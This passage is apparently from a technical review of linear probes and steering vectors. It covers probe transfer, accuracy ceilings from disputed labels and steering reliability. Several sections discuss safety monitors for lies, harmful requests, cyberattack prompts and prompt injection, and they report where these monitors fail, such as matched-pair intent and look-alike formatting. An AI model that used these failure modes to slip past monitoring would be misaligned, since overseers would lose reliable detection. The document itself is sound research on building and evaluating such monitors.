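For example, take the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3), and suppose the two entries of the activations are uncorrelated, with variances of 100 and 1. The ordinary cosine is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so the probes seem nearly opposite. The weighted cosine is (100 − 9)/(100 + 9), or about 0.83, and the probes rank most texts similarly. In the actual data, fewer than 100 of the 8,192 dimensions carry most of the variation, so probes can differ in many dimensions with little effect on how they rank texts. Unlike the ordinary cosine, the weighted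 cosine also stays the same when an entry is recorded in different units.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. This is less surprising given that the weighted cosine is a correlation between the transferred probe's scores and those of a probe trained on the test domain. The latter classifies that domain almost perfectly, so any probe with similar scores must classify it well too. The weighted cosine is better for describing transfer than for predicting it, because it requires a probe trained on labels from the test domain, and anyone with those labels can measure transfer directly.

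This weakens one of Azizian and colleagues' arguments, because a low ordinary cosine similarity doesn't show that two tasks use different information. It doesn't affect the failures on held-out tasks, which don't depend on any cosine similarity.

### Shared or separate directions

A jointly trained probe can succeed even when domains don't share a direction, because wide margins can keep its accuracy high despite heavy dilution. The table applies the formulas above to three hypothetical models. In each, a researcher averages the concept directions of seven domains and tests the result on one of them, then averages six and tests on the seventh.

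| Cosine between any two domains' directions | d-prime with own direction | AUROC, all seven in training | AUROC, held-out domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.3 | 4.75 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| 0 | 8 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Joint training gives the same result in all three cases, and only the held-out domain distinguishes them. Ying and colleagues' joint probe was trained on labeled examples of sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies, so its recovery on those two sets is not evidence that it would detect a new kind of lie. Its first direction ranged in accuracy from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. Ten perpendicular directions with a d-prime of 8 each would give about 90% accuracy.

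Reporting d-prime along with AUROC would help show whether the domains' directions overlap. If the joint direction keeps more than 1/√k of the d-prime that each domain's own direction achieves, in all k domains, then those directions can't all be perpendicular (again assuming equal noise). AUROC can't show this when it is close to 1 for both the joint direction and the domain's own direction.

Transfer between domains is stronger evidence, and a probe trained on one of the five types of statement works on the others, so the types clearly have something in common. Ying and colleagues tested this further by removing from the activations everything that let a linear probe tell true from false in one type of statement, then retraining probes on the other types. The retrained probes remained perfect within their own domains, which would not have happened if all types relied on a single direction.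 Transfer between the remaining types survived in some cases and collapsed in others, whereas it would have been unchanged if each type had only its own direction. The pattern is best explained by directions that several types share, but not all. A simple model of shared directions, fitted to these results, assigned most weight to directions common to three to six domains.

They also extracted several perpendicular directions that each worked in all ten datasets, by training a joint probe, removing its direction and training again. This is weaker evidence of generality because every dataset took part in the training, and because removing a logistic regression's weight direction usually leaves part of the gap between the poles, so the next probe can find the same difference again. After removing these and other shared directions, they found others that worked in one domain and were near chance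 in most of the rest. These domain-specific directions also steered the model better (see the section on steering).

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest, partly because they measured different things. A model that reads "Berlin is the capital of France" almost certainly has the information to recognize the error, but one that gives a wrong answer to an obscure trivia question may not. In that case, a probe can at best detect uncertainty or the difficulty of the question, and those signals may differ between arithmetic and biology. The evidence supports a truth direction that works across several kinds of simple statement in large models, but not one that detects every lie or shows whether a model's answer to an arbitrary question is right.

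### Choosing domains

If domains overlap a little, adding more improves performance on new ones, up to a limit. With a cosine of 0.1 between any two domains, a vector averaged over six keeps 20% of a new domain's d-prime and a vector averaged over 40 keeps 29%. The limit is 32%, however many domains are added. Ying and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues, who found that training on more than 40 datasets gave much better transfer than training on one. When Azizian and colleagues held out one dataset, they trained on at most six others, so a larger mix might have done somewhat better on their tasks.

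Adding topics to a dataset does not necessarily add domains in the relevant sense. In *Rift* (2026), a probe trained on a small Qwen model's lies about geography detected lies about science and history with an AUROC of 1.000, and every other combination of the three subjects gave the same score. The paper acknowledges that all the lies came from the same template, which the probe may have learned to detect instead of lying. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes deception probes trained on different sets of facts, including 11 new ones, and tested on ten more realistic datasets. The subject and structure of the training facts accounted for only 2.5% of the variation in performance, so collecting more kinds of true and false sentences would do little to improve such a probe.

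Conversely, a single topic can contain several domains. Poulis and colleagues used the same facts about cities in tasks that required different amounts of work. At layer 25, the probe trained on single statements also worked on negated statements and on pairs of statements joined by "and", but it did much worse on statements about how many of five listed cities are in Germany. A probe trained on lists of two cities, which require only direct comparison, got an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five got 0.82. In arithmetic, a probe trained on problems with two operations likewise scored below 0.65 on problems with three.

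Changing the prompt can change the concept vector even within one domain. In many layers, probes for simple facts trained with a prompt asking whether the statement was correct were almost perpendicular to probes trained on the statement alone. Adding the question also improved transfer between some domains. A probe trained on one-step arithmetic separated true from false statements about cities perfectly with the question, compared with an AUROC of 0.96 without it. If only some examples in a mixed dataset ask for a judgment, the dataset therefore needs both kinds of prompt on both sides of the contrast.

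*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), a study of questions that lack the information needed to answer them, gives a useful test for mixtures. It trains on all domains but one, tests on the one left out, and chooses the layer from the training data alone. It also compares the angle between two domains' concept gaps with the angle between the gaps from two halves of the same dataset, which shows how much of the disagreement between domains is sampling noise.

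Researchers can also restrict a probe to part of the activation space. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), probes for deception and sycophancy used only the few directions along which a model's activations varied most between personas. These probes transferred between datasets better than probes on the full activations. Discarding the other directions removes many cues specific to one dataset, but it would also remove any part of the concept that lies along those directions.

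### Mixed data and calibration

A calibrated probe's scores have to match actual probabilities, not only rank examples. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how often a model would answer a question correctly in 100 attempts, using only the activations on the question. They measured the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted and actual success rates, where lower is better.

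They trained one probe on trivia questions (TriviaQA), one on grade-school word problems (GSM8K), and one on both, then tested all three on other datasets. In each cell below, the first number is the score of the better single-dataset probe, and the second is the score of the mixed probe.

| Test questions | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3-8B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, obscure facts | 0.040 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.061 | 0.089 → 0.071 |
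| MATH, competition problems | 0.050 → 0.055 | 0.068 → 0.138 | 0.028 → 0.055 |
| AIME, harder competition problems | 0.132 → 0.113 | 0.108 → 0.095 | 0.125 → 0.118 |
| MMLU, exams in many subjects | 0.114 → 0.130 | 0.112 → 0.142 | 0.107 → 0.082 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science | 0.123 → 0.114 | 0.137 → 0.168 | 0.151 → 0.126 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that mixing datasets generally helps on related tasks but not reliably on unrelated ones. Among the related tasks, the mixed probe was the best of the three on AIME but worse than the word-problem probe on MATH, and this held for every model. On the two general exams, mixing helped gpt-oss-20b and hurt Qwen3-8B. Comparing the mixed probe with the better single-dataset probe is somewhat unfair, since nobody would know in advance which single dataset would do better. The AIME test also had only 90 questions.

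The mixture contained equal numbers of word problems and trivia questions, but it was far from balanced in the sense of the pooling formula. On the test sets, gpt-oss-20b answered 96% of the word problems and 65% of the trivia questions correctly. If the training questions were about as hard, word problems supplied 60% of the correct answers and only 11% of the wrong ones. A difference in means would then include about half of the distance between the two kinds of question. These probes used a different estimator, but topic could help them predict correctness for the same reason. Relying on topic is legitimate within the mixture, because the model is better at word problems, but it becomes misleading when the probe is applied to a hard mathematical problem.

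The largest errors came from differences in average difficulty. The probe trained on gpt-oss-20b's word problems had a Brier score of 0.86 on SimpleQA, where the model is right 4% of the time. Predicting a 96% success rate for every question would have scored 0.85. Shifting the probe's predictions would remove most of that error, and a few dozen labeled questions from the new domain would probably be enough to estimate the shift. This would not change how the probe ranks the questions.

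## Boundary cases and the ceiling on accuracy

Researchers usually build concept vectors from clear examples, but many real texts express a concept only partly, or in a way that readers dispute. These boundary cases come in at least four kinds, shown here for honesty:

- weak expression: an advertisement calls a tiny apartment "cozy"
- mixed expression: a witness gives the true time of a meeting but a false location
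- missing context: a suspect says "I was home all evening", and nothing in the text shows whether this is true
- disputed definition: a seller answers every question truthfully but never mentions the leaking roof, which only some people would call dishonest

A better direction or threshold may help with weak or mixed expression of a concept, but not with cases where the label can't be determined from the text alone because context is missing or people dispute the concept's definition.

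### The ceiling from disputed labels

Suppose annotators split evenly on a share b of the test items and agree on the rest, and each item's label comes from one annotator chosen at random. A classifier can get every undisputed item right. On an evenly split item it matches the label half the time, whatever it answers. Its expected accuracy is therefore at most

(1 − b) + b/2 = 1 − b/2

If b is 20%, the ceiling is 90%. For unequal splits, write p for the chance that an item's label is positive. The best a classifier can do is give the likelier label, which is wrong a share min(p, 1 − p) of the time, so

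highest expected accuracy = 1 − average of min(p, 1 − p)

If annotators agree on 80% of the items, split 70–30 on 10% and split evenly on 10%, the ceiling is 1 − (0.1 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 92%.

The same formula applies when the classifier lacks context. Suppose one in ten people who ask how to scan a network for open ports plans to break in. A classifier that sees only the question should call it harmless, and it will be wrong 10% of the time. Information about who is asking would change p and could raise the ceiling.

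AUROC shows little of this problem. With equal numbers of positives and negatives, the best possible ranking puts the disputed items between the clear positives and the clear negatives. It misorders a random positive and negative only when both are disputed, and then only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore 1 − b²/2, where b is the share of items that are disputed. When b is 20%, this is 0.98.

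Estimating the ceiling takes more annotators than most datasets have. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) proposed putting the observed split for each item into the formula. With three annotators, an item that would split a large group evenly gets a unanimous label a quarter of the time and a 2–1 split otherwise, so its average minority share is 0.25 instead of 0.5. The ceiling of 90% would look like 95%. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) proved that on average this method never overstates the unavoidable error. As annotators are added, the bias shrinks quickly for lopsided items but slowly for evenly split ones.

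They also describe a case in which the estimated limit on accuracy was lower than the accuracy of an existing image classifier, which should be impossible. The annotators had seen shrunken photographs, whereas the original labels effectively came from full-size ones. A ceiling estimated from people who read a message without its thread could be too low for the same reason.

Labels from language models are a poor substitute for labels from a panel of people. *Bayesian Spectral Emotion Transition Discovery from Multi-Annotator Disagreement* (2026) cites a comparison in which models reliably matched the most common human label for emotions but not the spread of human opinion. Model labels are also unstable on contested items. In *Not Self-Decidable* (2026), Claude Opus reversed its label on 33% of contested items when they were reworded without changing their meaning, compared with 5% of undisputed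 ones.

### Why training at the poles is weak here

A contrastive prompt is designed to elicit a clear example of one pole, so the threshold ends up in a gap with hardly any data. Suppose clear positives average 3 standard deviations above the best threshold and clear negatives average 3 below it, while boundary positives and negatives average only 0.5 above and below.

| Test items | Accuracy at the best threshold | Accuracy with the threshold 1 standard deviation too high |
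|---|---|---|
| All clear | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| All boundary | 69% | 62% |
| 20% boundary | 94% | 92% |

Misplacing the threshold lowers accuracy by one point on the clear items and seven on the boundary items, so training on clear items gives little basis for choosing between the two thresholds. The 69% accuracy on boundary items also depends on each of them having a correct label. If annotators split evenly on those items, accuracy on them would be 50%, and accuracy on the mixed test would fall from 94% to the 90% ceiling.

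Accuracy at the poles is too high to rank concepts by difficulty. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) trained probes for 164 concepts at several stages of a model's training. After the untrained starting point, median accuracy was at least 99.8% at every stage, and about nine in ten probes reached 99%.

Two equally accurate classifiers can also put the boundary in different places. In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) searched within a fixed distance of each example's activation for a point where the classifier changes its answer. On handwritten digits, classifiers built on two image models differed in accuracy by about one percentage point, but the share of examples with such a point nearby differed by 65 points. Retraining the linear classifier on the same activations also changed how easily its answers flipped, while accuracy stayed almost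 the same.

### Harmful requests and their harmless twins

A vector built from clear-cut examples can also point in the wrong direction for boundary cases. Suppose harmful and everyday requests differ by 4 standard deviations in how dangerous their subject is, and by 2 in what the person wants to do. The difference in means is (4, 2), which separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.999. Harmful requests and legitimate ones on the same dangerous subjects differ only in what the person wants to do, which gets half the weight of the subject, so AUROC falls to 0.74. A threshold that catches 95% of the harmful requests also flags 77% of the legitimate ones.

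Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, found much the same pattern in five open models. Schwarz trained difference-in-means probes on harmful requests and ordinary instructions. The main test had 70 pairs of requests, each pair on a single subject, such as adapting malware to deploy it versus analyzing it for an authorized investigation. Language models wrote the pairs, and Schwarz reviewed each one by hand.

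| | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| AUROC, broad test | 0.996–0.999 |
| AUROC, matched pairs | 0.70–0.86 |
| Harmful requests caught in the pairs | 94–100% |
| Harmless twins blocked | 69–99% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts blocked | 0–1% |

XSTest, a common test, uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The probes scored almost perfectly on it, presumably because an innocent question containing an alarming word differs from a serious question about malware. Their score is therefore little evidence of how well they would classify security researchers' requests.

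Even with a new threshold chosen on some of the pairs, the average error on the others was 23 to 33%. Disputed labels explain little of that error. A language model that labeled the requests separately matched 94% of Schwarz's labels across all 450 pairs in the study's four sets, and leaving out pairs with directly conflicting labels changed AUROC by at most 0.023.

The activations did contain the distinction, since classifiers trained on activations for matched pairs from three of the models had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.995 on held-out pairs. But a classifier that used only word counts reached 0.955 with the same training, and adding activations to text-only methods gave no measurable improvement, so the pairs may differ in wording as well as intent.

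A version of discriminant analysis reached 0.945 to 0.974 using a separate collection of requests in 43 categories, without training on any of the pairs. This fits the example above, because discriminant analysis gives less weight to the danger of the subject if it varies widely within each pole.

### Hate speech

Ponde, Agarwal and Banerjee (2026), in *Are You Thinking What I'm Thinking?*, measured how far apart classes lie without training a classifier. For 100 sentences per class, they averaged the last layer's activations over each sentence. They then divided the cosine distance between classes by the distance within classes, so a ratio of 1 means no separation. They tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and BERT-large, a much smaller and older model.

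| Classes | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.41 | 1.49 |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.36 | 1.51 |
| Hateful and non-hateful tweets | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The classes still did not separate when the prompt included an instruction to classify each text as hate speech or not. Ponde and colleagues conclude that classes become harder to separate in the activations as the distinction becomes less clear to people. They suggest that this may correspond to annotators' disagreements about hate speech.

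Another explanation for the comparison is that the academic classes differ in subject and vocabulary, while both sets of tweets are about the 2020 US presidential election. Even a clear distinction within one subject, such as whether a tweet mentions voting by mail, might give a ratio near 1. The study also didn't measure how much annotators disagreed about these tweets. Some labels do look debatable. For example, one tweet in the hateful class reads "Worship of dictator trump."

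A ratio of 1.01 also leaves room for a useful classifier, as the earlier example with a ratio of 1.001 showed. Cosine distance is half the squared distance between two activations after scaling each to length 1. If texts vary equally in D independent directions, the ratio is therefore about

1 + (d-prime)² / (2D)

The unrounded ratio for the tweets was 1.012. With 100 independent directions, this ratio corresponds to a d-prime of 1.5 and an AUROC of 0.86 along the best direction. Ponde and colleagues say that poor separation doesn't make classification impossible, and they call their results indicative because they used small samples and a single layer.

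A test of an actual direction, for toxicity rather than hate speech, also had poor results. In *A Shared Valence Axis Across Modern LLMs and Human EEG* (2026), directions built from generated stories had an average AUROC of 0.97 on 20 concepts, but the toxicity direction scored only 0.59 on real online comments. The paper suggests that toxicity may need more than one direction, or that the generator's safety training may have made its toxic stories too mild.

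### Building the vector at the border

If the trouble comes from training at the poles, one answer is to build the vector from examples near the border. Walker (2024), in *Concept Boundary Vectors*, did this for images in three steps:

1. For each activation in one class, find the nearest activation in the other class, and repeat in the opposite direction.
2. Keep the pairs that these searches identify as lying along the border, subtract one activation from the other, and scale each difference to length 1.
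3. Find the vector with the highest average cosine similarity to these differences.

The result is close to Nguyen and Leng's sum of scaled differences, but with nearest neighbors in place of matched prompts.

In a small network that reads handwritten digits, Walker compared these boundary vectors with vectors from ordinary linear classifiers. For almost every pair of digits, a step along the boundary vector raised the network's score for the target digit more than a step along the classifier's vector did. The boundary vector also turned a 0 into a 2 with a smaller step. Boundary vectors combined more consistently too. For example, adding the vectors from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 was more likely to give something close to the vector from 0 to 2.

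These tests measure influence on the network, and Walker did not measure accuracy on ambiguous digits. The digit vectors came only from images the network had classified correctly, so "border" here means the nearest clear examples. The method may also transfer poorly to language models. With thousands of dimensions, a text's nearest neighbor in the other class can be almost as far away as any other text, so which text counts as nearest may be mostly noise.

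### Hard negatives

Researchers can also write border cases themselves as hard negatives, which are texts that resemble the positives but lack the concept. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, trained probes for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads. They used two kinds of hard negative in training. A clean twin is the same moment in the same task without the hidden text, and a look-alike puts a harmless notice in the attack's formatting.

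The table gives the median share of harmless cases that the probes flagged across six open models. All the probes use the same type of classifier. The last column covers requests meant for people, such as a reminder to bring a laptop to a workshop, which were not in any probe's training data.

| Training data | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Instructions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57% | 96% | 85% |
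| Standard plus clean twins | 22% | 89% | 50% |
| Standard plus look-alikes | 37% | 12% | 42% |
| Standard plus both | 16% | 9% | 26% |

Each kind of hard negative mainly reduced errors on texts of that kind. Adding clean twins barely helped with look-alikes, so a researcher has to anticipate which harmless texts will cause false alarms. The hard negatives did have some wider benefit, as false alarms on instructions to people fell from 85% to 26%. Every probe had an AUROC near 1 on the usual benchmark, which compares attacks with other moments in attacked conversations, so that benchmark would not have shown the improvement.

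The full training set also included attacks without their special formatting. In applications absent from training, probes trained on this set raised few false alarms but caught only 58% of these plain-text attacks at the default threshold, while a standard probe caught 95%. However, they ranked the attacks above their clean twins more reliably than the standard probe did (AUROC 0.85 against 0.78), so much of the loss came from a threshold that was too high for these applications.

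Boundary cases remain harder to classify than ordinary prompts, even with hard negatives in training. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The hard negatives were legitimate security questions, such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked. A simple linear probe flagged 1% of ordinary prompts and 11% of these questions. The language model Gemini 2.5 Flash, instructed to classify the same prompts, flagged 0.3% and 14%, so the difficulty isn't specific to linear probes.

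Part of that gap was deliberate. When the researchers chose thresholds, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a hard negative, because ordinary prompts are far more common.

### Abstaining near the threshold

A classifier can abstain when a score is close to the threshold. On the earlier test set with 20% boundary items, a classifier that abstains whenever the score is within 1.5 standard deviations of the threshold would abstain on 82% of the boundary items and 7% of the clear ones, or 22% of the total. Accuracy on the rest would rise from 94% to 99.4%.

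A reviewer may be able to settle some of the boundary cases in the other 22% by looking up missing context or reading a weak expression more carefully. If the definition is in dispute, the reviewer's answer only adds another opinion.

Kramár and colleagues relied on the probe alone when its score was very low or very high, and passed the uncertain cases in between, about 8% of the total, to a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. The combination had a lower weighted error than either the probe or Gemini alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost of running Gemini on every case. The error bars were wide, so the lower cost is better established than the lower error.

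Abstention fails when a text belongs to neither pole but still gets an extreme score. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, tested this with statements about invented places, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." They used conformal prediction to let probes trained on true and false statements abstain. This method uses labeled examples to set cutoffs so that the returned set of labels includes the correct one at a guaranteed rate. The probes still often confidently classified the invented statements as true or false. The guarantee holds only for texts like the ones used to set the cutoffs.

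Classifiers trained with a third class, "neither", worked much better across 16 models. Their directions for "true" and "false" were not exact opposites, so a single axis with an uncertain middle described the data poorly.

### Graded labels, separate scores and narrower concepts

Graded labels keep the information that a majority vote discards. If 60% of annotators call a reply flattering, a probe can learn to predict 0.6, and a prediction of 0.5 for an evenly split item counts as correct instead of half wrong. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a growing literature that supports training on such labels. There is less evidence that they improve concept vectors. *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations* (2026) found that activations varied more for answers on which two automatic labeling methods disagreed. The paper proposes training probes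 on a weighted average of the two labels but leaves the experiment to future work.

Researchers could also generate texts at several intensities, although asking for "slightly" and "somewhat" flattering replies may not produce texts that differ in intensity. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (2026) tested how a model converts intensity words into numbers. The model typically gave 0.50 for "slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly", and its answers for ten words took only five distinct values. The study measured output, so the model's activations may still differ between these words. If researchers use such words to generate training texts, people should check that the texts are in the intended order of intensity.

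Reporting accuracy on boundary cases separately is easy and prevents a common misunderstanding, because overall accuracy depends on the share of boundary cases in the test set. In the earlier example, the same classifier scores 94% on a test set with 20% boundary items and 85% on one with 50%. Choo and colleagues report their results separately. Their probe on Llama 3.1 8B got every part of the label right for 94% of ordinary requests and 60% of misleading ones. The boundary set also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. With a true accuracy of 69%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points for 40 items and about 2 for 400.

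When people dispute the definition, the most promising response is to split the concept. Annotators who disagree about whether the seller with the leaking roof is dishonest may all agree that the seller said nothing false and concealed something important. Separate vectors for false statements and for concealment could then have higher accuracy ceilings than one vector for dishonesty. Whoever runs the monitor must still decide whether concealment counts as dishonesty, but that decision is now explicit and doesn't depend on which annotators labeled the data. Splitting the concept does require building more vectors, and they are likely to overlap.

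Retraining a probe under each proposed definition shows how much a dispute over the definition matters. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, did something similar for truth in 21 models. They counted fictional or invented statements as true, retrained the probe, and checked which ordinary true statements it no longer accepted. The median share of ordinary true statements it stopped accepting was below 8% in every domain. These statements often involved obscure words or loose categories, such as "A violin is a string." Researchers can use such a list to choose which texts to show annotators before settling on a definition.

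## Whether a direction that separates a concept also steers it

A probe can classify texts perfectly from a part of the activation that the model never uses. For example, two entries of the activation might rise together in every deceptive text, while later layers use only the first. A probe on the second entry would have an AUROC of 1, but adding any amount to that entry would not change the model's writing. Steering can reveal this because it changes the activation along one direction while the prompt stays the same.

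Steering is worse at revealing that a vector is partly wrong. In the same example, the difference in means gives both entries equal weight. Adding it makes the model more deceptive, even though half of the vector's squared length has no effect. A vector that steers the model therefore has a component that affects the model's behavior, but much of the vector may have no effect.

Most researchers steer with some version of this formula:

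h′ = h + α × n × v / |v|

Here h is the activation, v is the concept vector, n is the typical length of an activation at that layer, and α is the strength coefficient. Including n gives α roughly the same meaning in different layers and models. A negative α pushes h toward the opposite pole.

If α is 0.5 and v is orthogonal to the activation, the new activation has a cosine of 0.5/√1.25, or about 0.45, with v. In Qwen3-8B, that is nearly 30 times the typical cosine between random directions, and ordinary text may never produce a cosine that large. Steering can therefore fail because the vector is wrong, because α is too small to matter, or because α is so large that the output becomes incoherent.

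### Agreement between pairs

Steering often fails, and Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) warned in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* that it fails for many behaviors even when researchers try every layer and a range of strengths. Braun then looked for the causes in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behavior and personality. The vectors came from 250 pairs per behavior, run through Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering was more reliable when the differences within pairs pointed in similar directions and when the resulting vector separated the poles better, as measured by d-prime.

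The formula for averaging over several domains also shows why agreement between pairs matters. Scale each pair's difference to length 1, and let c be the average cosine between the differences from two pairs. The average cosine between one pair's difference and the vector averaged over N pairs is

√(c + (1 − c)/N)

With 250 pairs, this is 0.50 if c is 0.25, but only 0.21 if c is 0.04. At 0.21, adding the vector moves a typical example mostly at right angles to the difference within its own pair.

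Braun also built vectors from seven kinds of prompt for each behavior. The vectors pointed in different directions but steered similarly well, so good steering doesn't show that a vector is the only direction for a behavior, or even the best one.

Braun attributes unreliable steering to behaviors that a single direction approximates poorly. Robertson, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?*, argue that a useful direction often exists but takes a lot of searching to find, because the best layer and strength vary between concepts. They studied 20 concepts, such as apathy and a habit of describing everything in terms of cooking. For each concept, they applied five pairs of contrasting prompts to 100 questions, which gave 500 differences per layer. They then searched for the layer and strength that a language model scored highest for steering.

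The differences tended to agree most at the layers where steering worked. Across three models, searching only the 15 layers with the most agreement took an average of 8.2 trials to reach 95% of the best score, compared with 13.7 without this restriction. The restriction noticeably hurt steering for 8 of the 60 combinations of model and concept, by up to 10.8 points on a 100-point scale.

Two concepts with the same overall agreement can still differ in how their directions vary. Robertson and colleagues therefore define a concept's granularity at each layer as

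G = γ / A

where γ is the average cosine between differences from the same question and A is the average cosine between all the differences. They average G over the layers. A value near 1 means that the concept's direction is stable from one question to the next. If γ is 0.6 and A is 0.2, granularity is 3. The prompts largely agree on a direction for each question, but that direction rotates between questions, and a single vector is a poor compromise.

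Granularity had a correlation of −0.46 with the best steering score, so it accounts for about a fifth of the variation. The paper reports a p-value below 0.001, but a correlation of this size across 20 independent concepts would have a p-value of about 0.04. Concepts whose directions rotate tended to score lower even after an extended search for the best score, which weakens the claim that search is the main obstacle.

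### Access to the output

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, predicts steering from how easily the model's own output step can read the answer. This step normally reads only the last layer, but Billa applied it to the activations at every layer and measured linear access:

A(layer) = share of prompts for which the correct next token gets the highest score

Billa tested 24 binary concepts, such as whether a number is odd or even. In each of five models, a concept's highest linear access correlated at 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest increase that steering produced in the target token's probability.

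Some of that correlation comes from concepts with almost no access, which hardly steer. Among concepts with access above 0.1, the correlation was about 0.5 in two of the models and 0.84 to 0.93 in the other three. Gender was one exception. It had an access of 0.50, but steering raised the probability of "she" by only 0.012. Billa attributes this to the probability already being about 0.4, which left little room for it to rise, but it could still have more than doubled.

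The gap between detecting a concept and steering it was clearest in the early layers of Gemma 2 2B. A trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. In a demonstration on the same model, Billa tried to redirect prompts about London to Paris. Steering halfway through the model's 26 layers had no effect, but steering at layer 22 made the model complete "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France".

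These results may not extend to broader concepts. Raising the score for "Paris" shortly before the output is close to inserting the answer, so we learn little from it about how the model reasons about Paris. Honesty and flattery have no single correct token, and some broad behaviors can be steered from the middle layers. In Billa's own test of refusal, a difference in means worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model.

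### The best probe and the best steering vector

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested a whole range of directions between discriminant analysis and the difference in means:

w = (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

Here λ is the constant added to the diagonal of the covariance matrix. In the earlier example with variances of 1 and 9, a λ of 0 gives the direction (9, 1), a λ of 5 gives (7, 3), and a very large λ gives a direction close to (1, 1), which is the difference in means.

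Steering more strongly changes the model's output more, including in ways unrelated to the concept. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared directions at strengths that changed the model's next-token predictions on neutral sentences by the same average amount. They tested truthfulness and sentiment at ten layers in each of three models. In 59 of the 60 combinations of concept, layer and model, the directions that steered best were at least as close to the difference in means as the directions that classified best. At the main layer, the best probe was never the best steering vector.

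This is consistent with the worst-case argument for adding a difference in means. For sentiment, however, an intermediate direction steered 27 to 56% more strongly than the difference in means. This advantage shrank or disappeared when the vectors came from texts that matched the steering prompts.

A single intervention can also use one direction for reading and another for writing. ZhiW (2026), in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”*, analyzes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra edited the weights of a small Qwen model that tended to get stuck in loops on math problems. The edit turned out to be equivalent to steering along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activation:

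h′ = h + (s · h)v

The vector s determines how hard to push, and v determines where. Training s separately while keeping v fixed improved the results further.

A direction can also detect truth well but steer it poorly. Ying and colleagues found that steering along directions specific to one domain made Llama 3.3 70B more confident in correct answers relative to wrong ones, while steering along the direction that detected truth in every domain made performance slightly worse. They suggest that the model may represent truth in general without using that representation to produce its answers. But they obtained these directions from logistic regression, which is designed for classification. A difference in means averaged over all the domains might steer better, so the result may not apply to other general truth directions.

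### Vectors that steer backward

A vector can also separate a concept well but steer the model away from it. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied attention heads, the parts of an attention layer that each add their own output to the residual stream. They built a difference-in-means vector from each head's output and steered one head at a time. For each of the 15 combinations of five concepts and three models, they selected three heads whose vectors steered away from the concept.

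One head in Qwen 2.5 14B separated wealth-seeking answers from the alternatives with an AUROC of 0.97, but adding more of its vector steadily lowered the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers. In earlier studies, steering backfired on 3 to 50% of examples, mostly with vectors that separated the poles poorly. Torop and colleagues found 45 heads whose vectors separate the poles well but, on average, steer the model in the wrong direction. Because they searched for such heads, the count doesn't show how common these heads are.

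An attention head that dampens a concept can separate prompts with the concept from prompts without it, yet steer the model away from the concept when amplified. Suppose the other heads add 3 to the model's score for a concept when it is present, and this head subtracts 1. The total is 2 when the concept is present and 0 when it is absent. The head's output separates the two cases perfectly, but amplifying it lowers the total. Adding the difference in means for all the heads together would raise the total by 2, which may be a reason to steer the residual stream instead of a single head.

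Nobody has shown that the real inverted heads work like this. Torop and colleagues found that steering them usually lowered the concept's score in later heads, but they treat this as a symptom, not an explanation. The symptom is useful because it can be measured without generating text. Whether the score in later heads rose or fell correctly classified 81% of 90 vectors as normal or inverted.

Inference-Time Intervention steers the heads with the highest AUROCs. Reversing the vectors of the heads that appeared inverted in this test improved its results in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9 to 138%. The original method apparently pushed some heads the wrong way because it relies on the assumption that a vector that detects a concept also promotes it.

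### One direction, four tasks

In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) challenges the common assumptions that moving further along a concept direction adds more of the same concept and that adding two concept vectors combines their concepts.

Hewitt used gradient descent to find vectors that made chosen responses more likely. One of them steered a model toward four different tasks, including negative sentiment, at four different strengths. In another experiment, two vectors steered toward different tasks, but their sum steered toward an unrelated third task.

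A linear response could not produce either result. If a later layer took a weighted sum of the activations, with weights w, adding αv would change that sum by α(w · v). Doubling α would double the change, so a task could not switch on at one strength and off again at a higher one. The effect of adding two vectors would be the sum of their separate effects.

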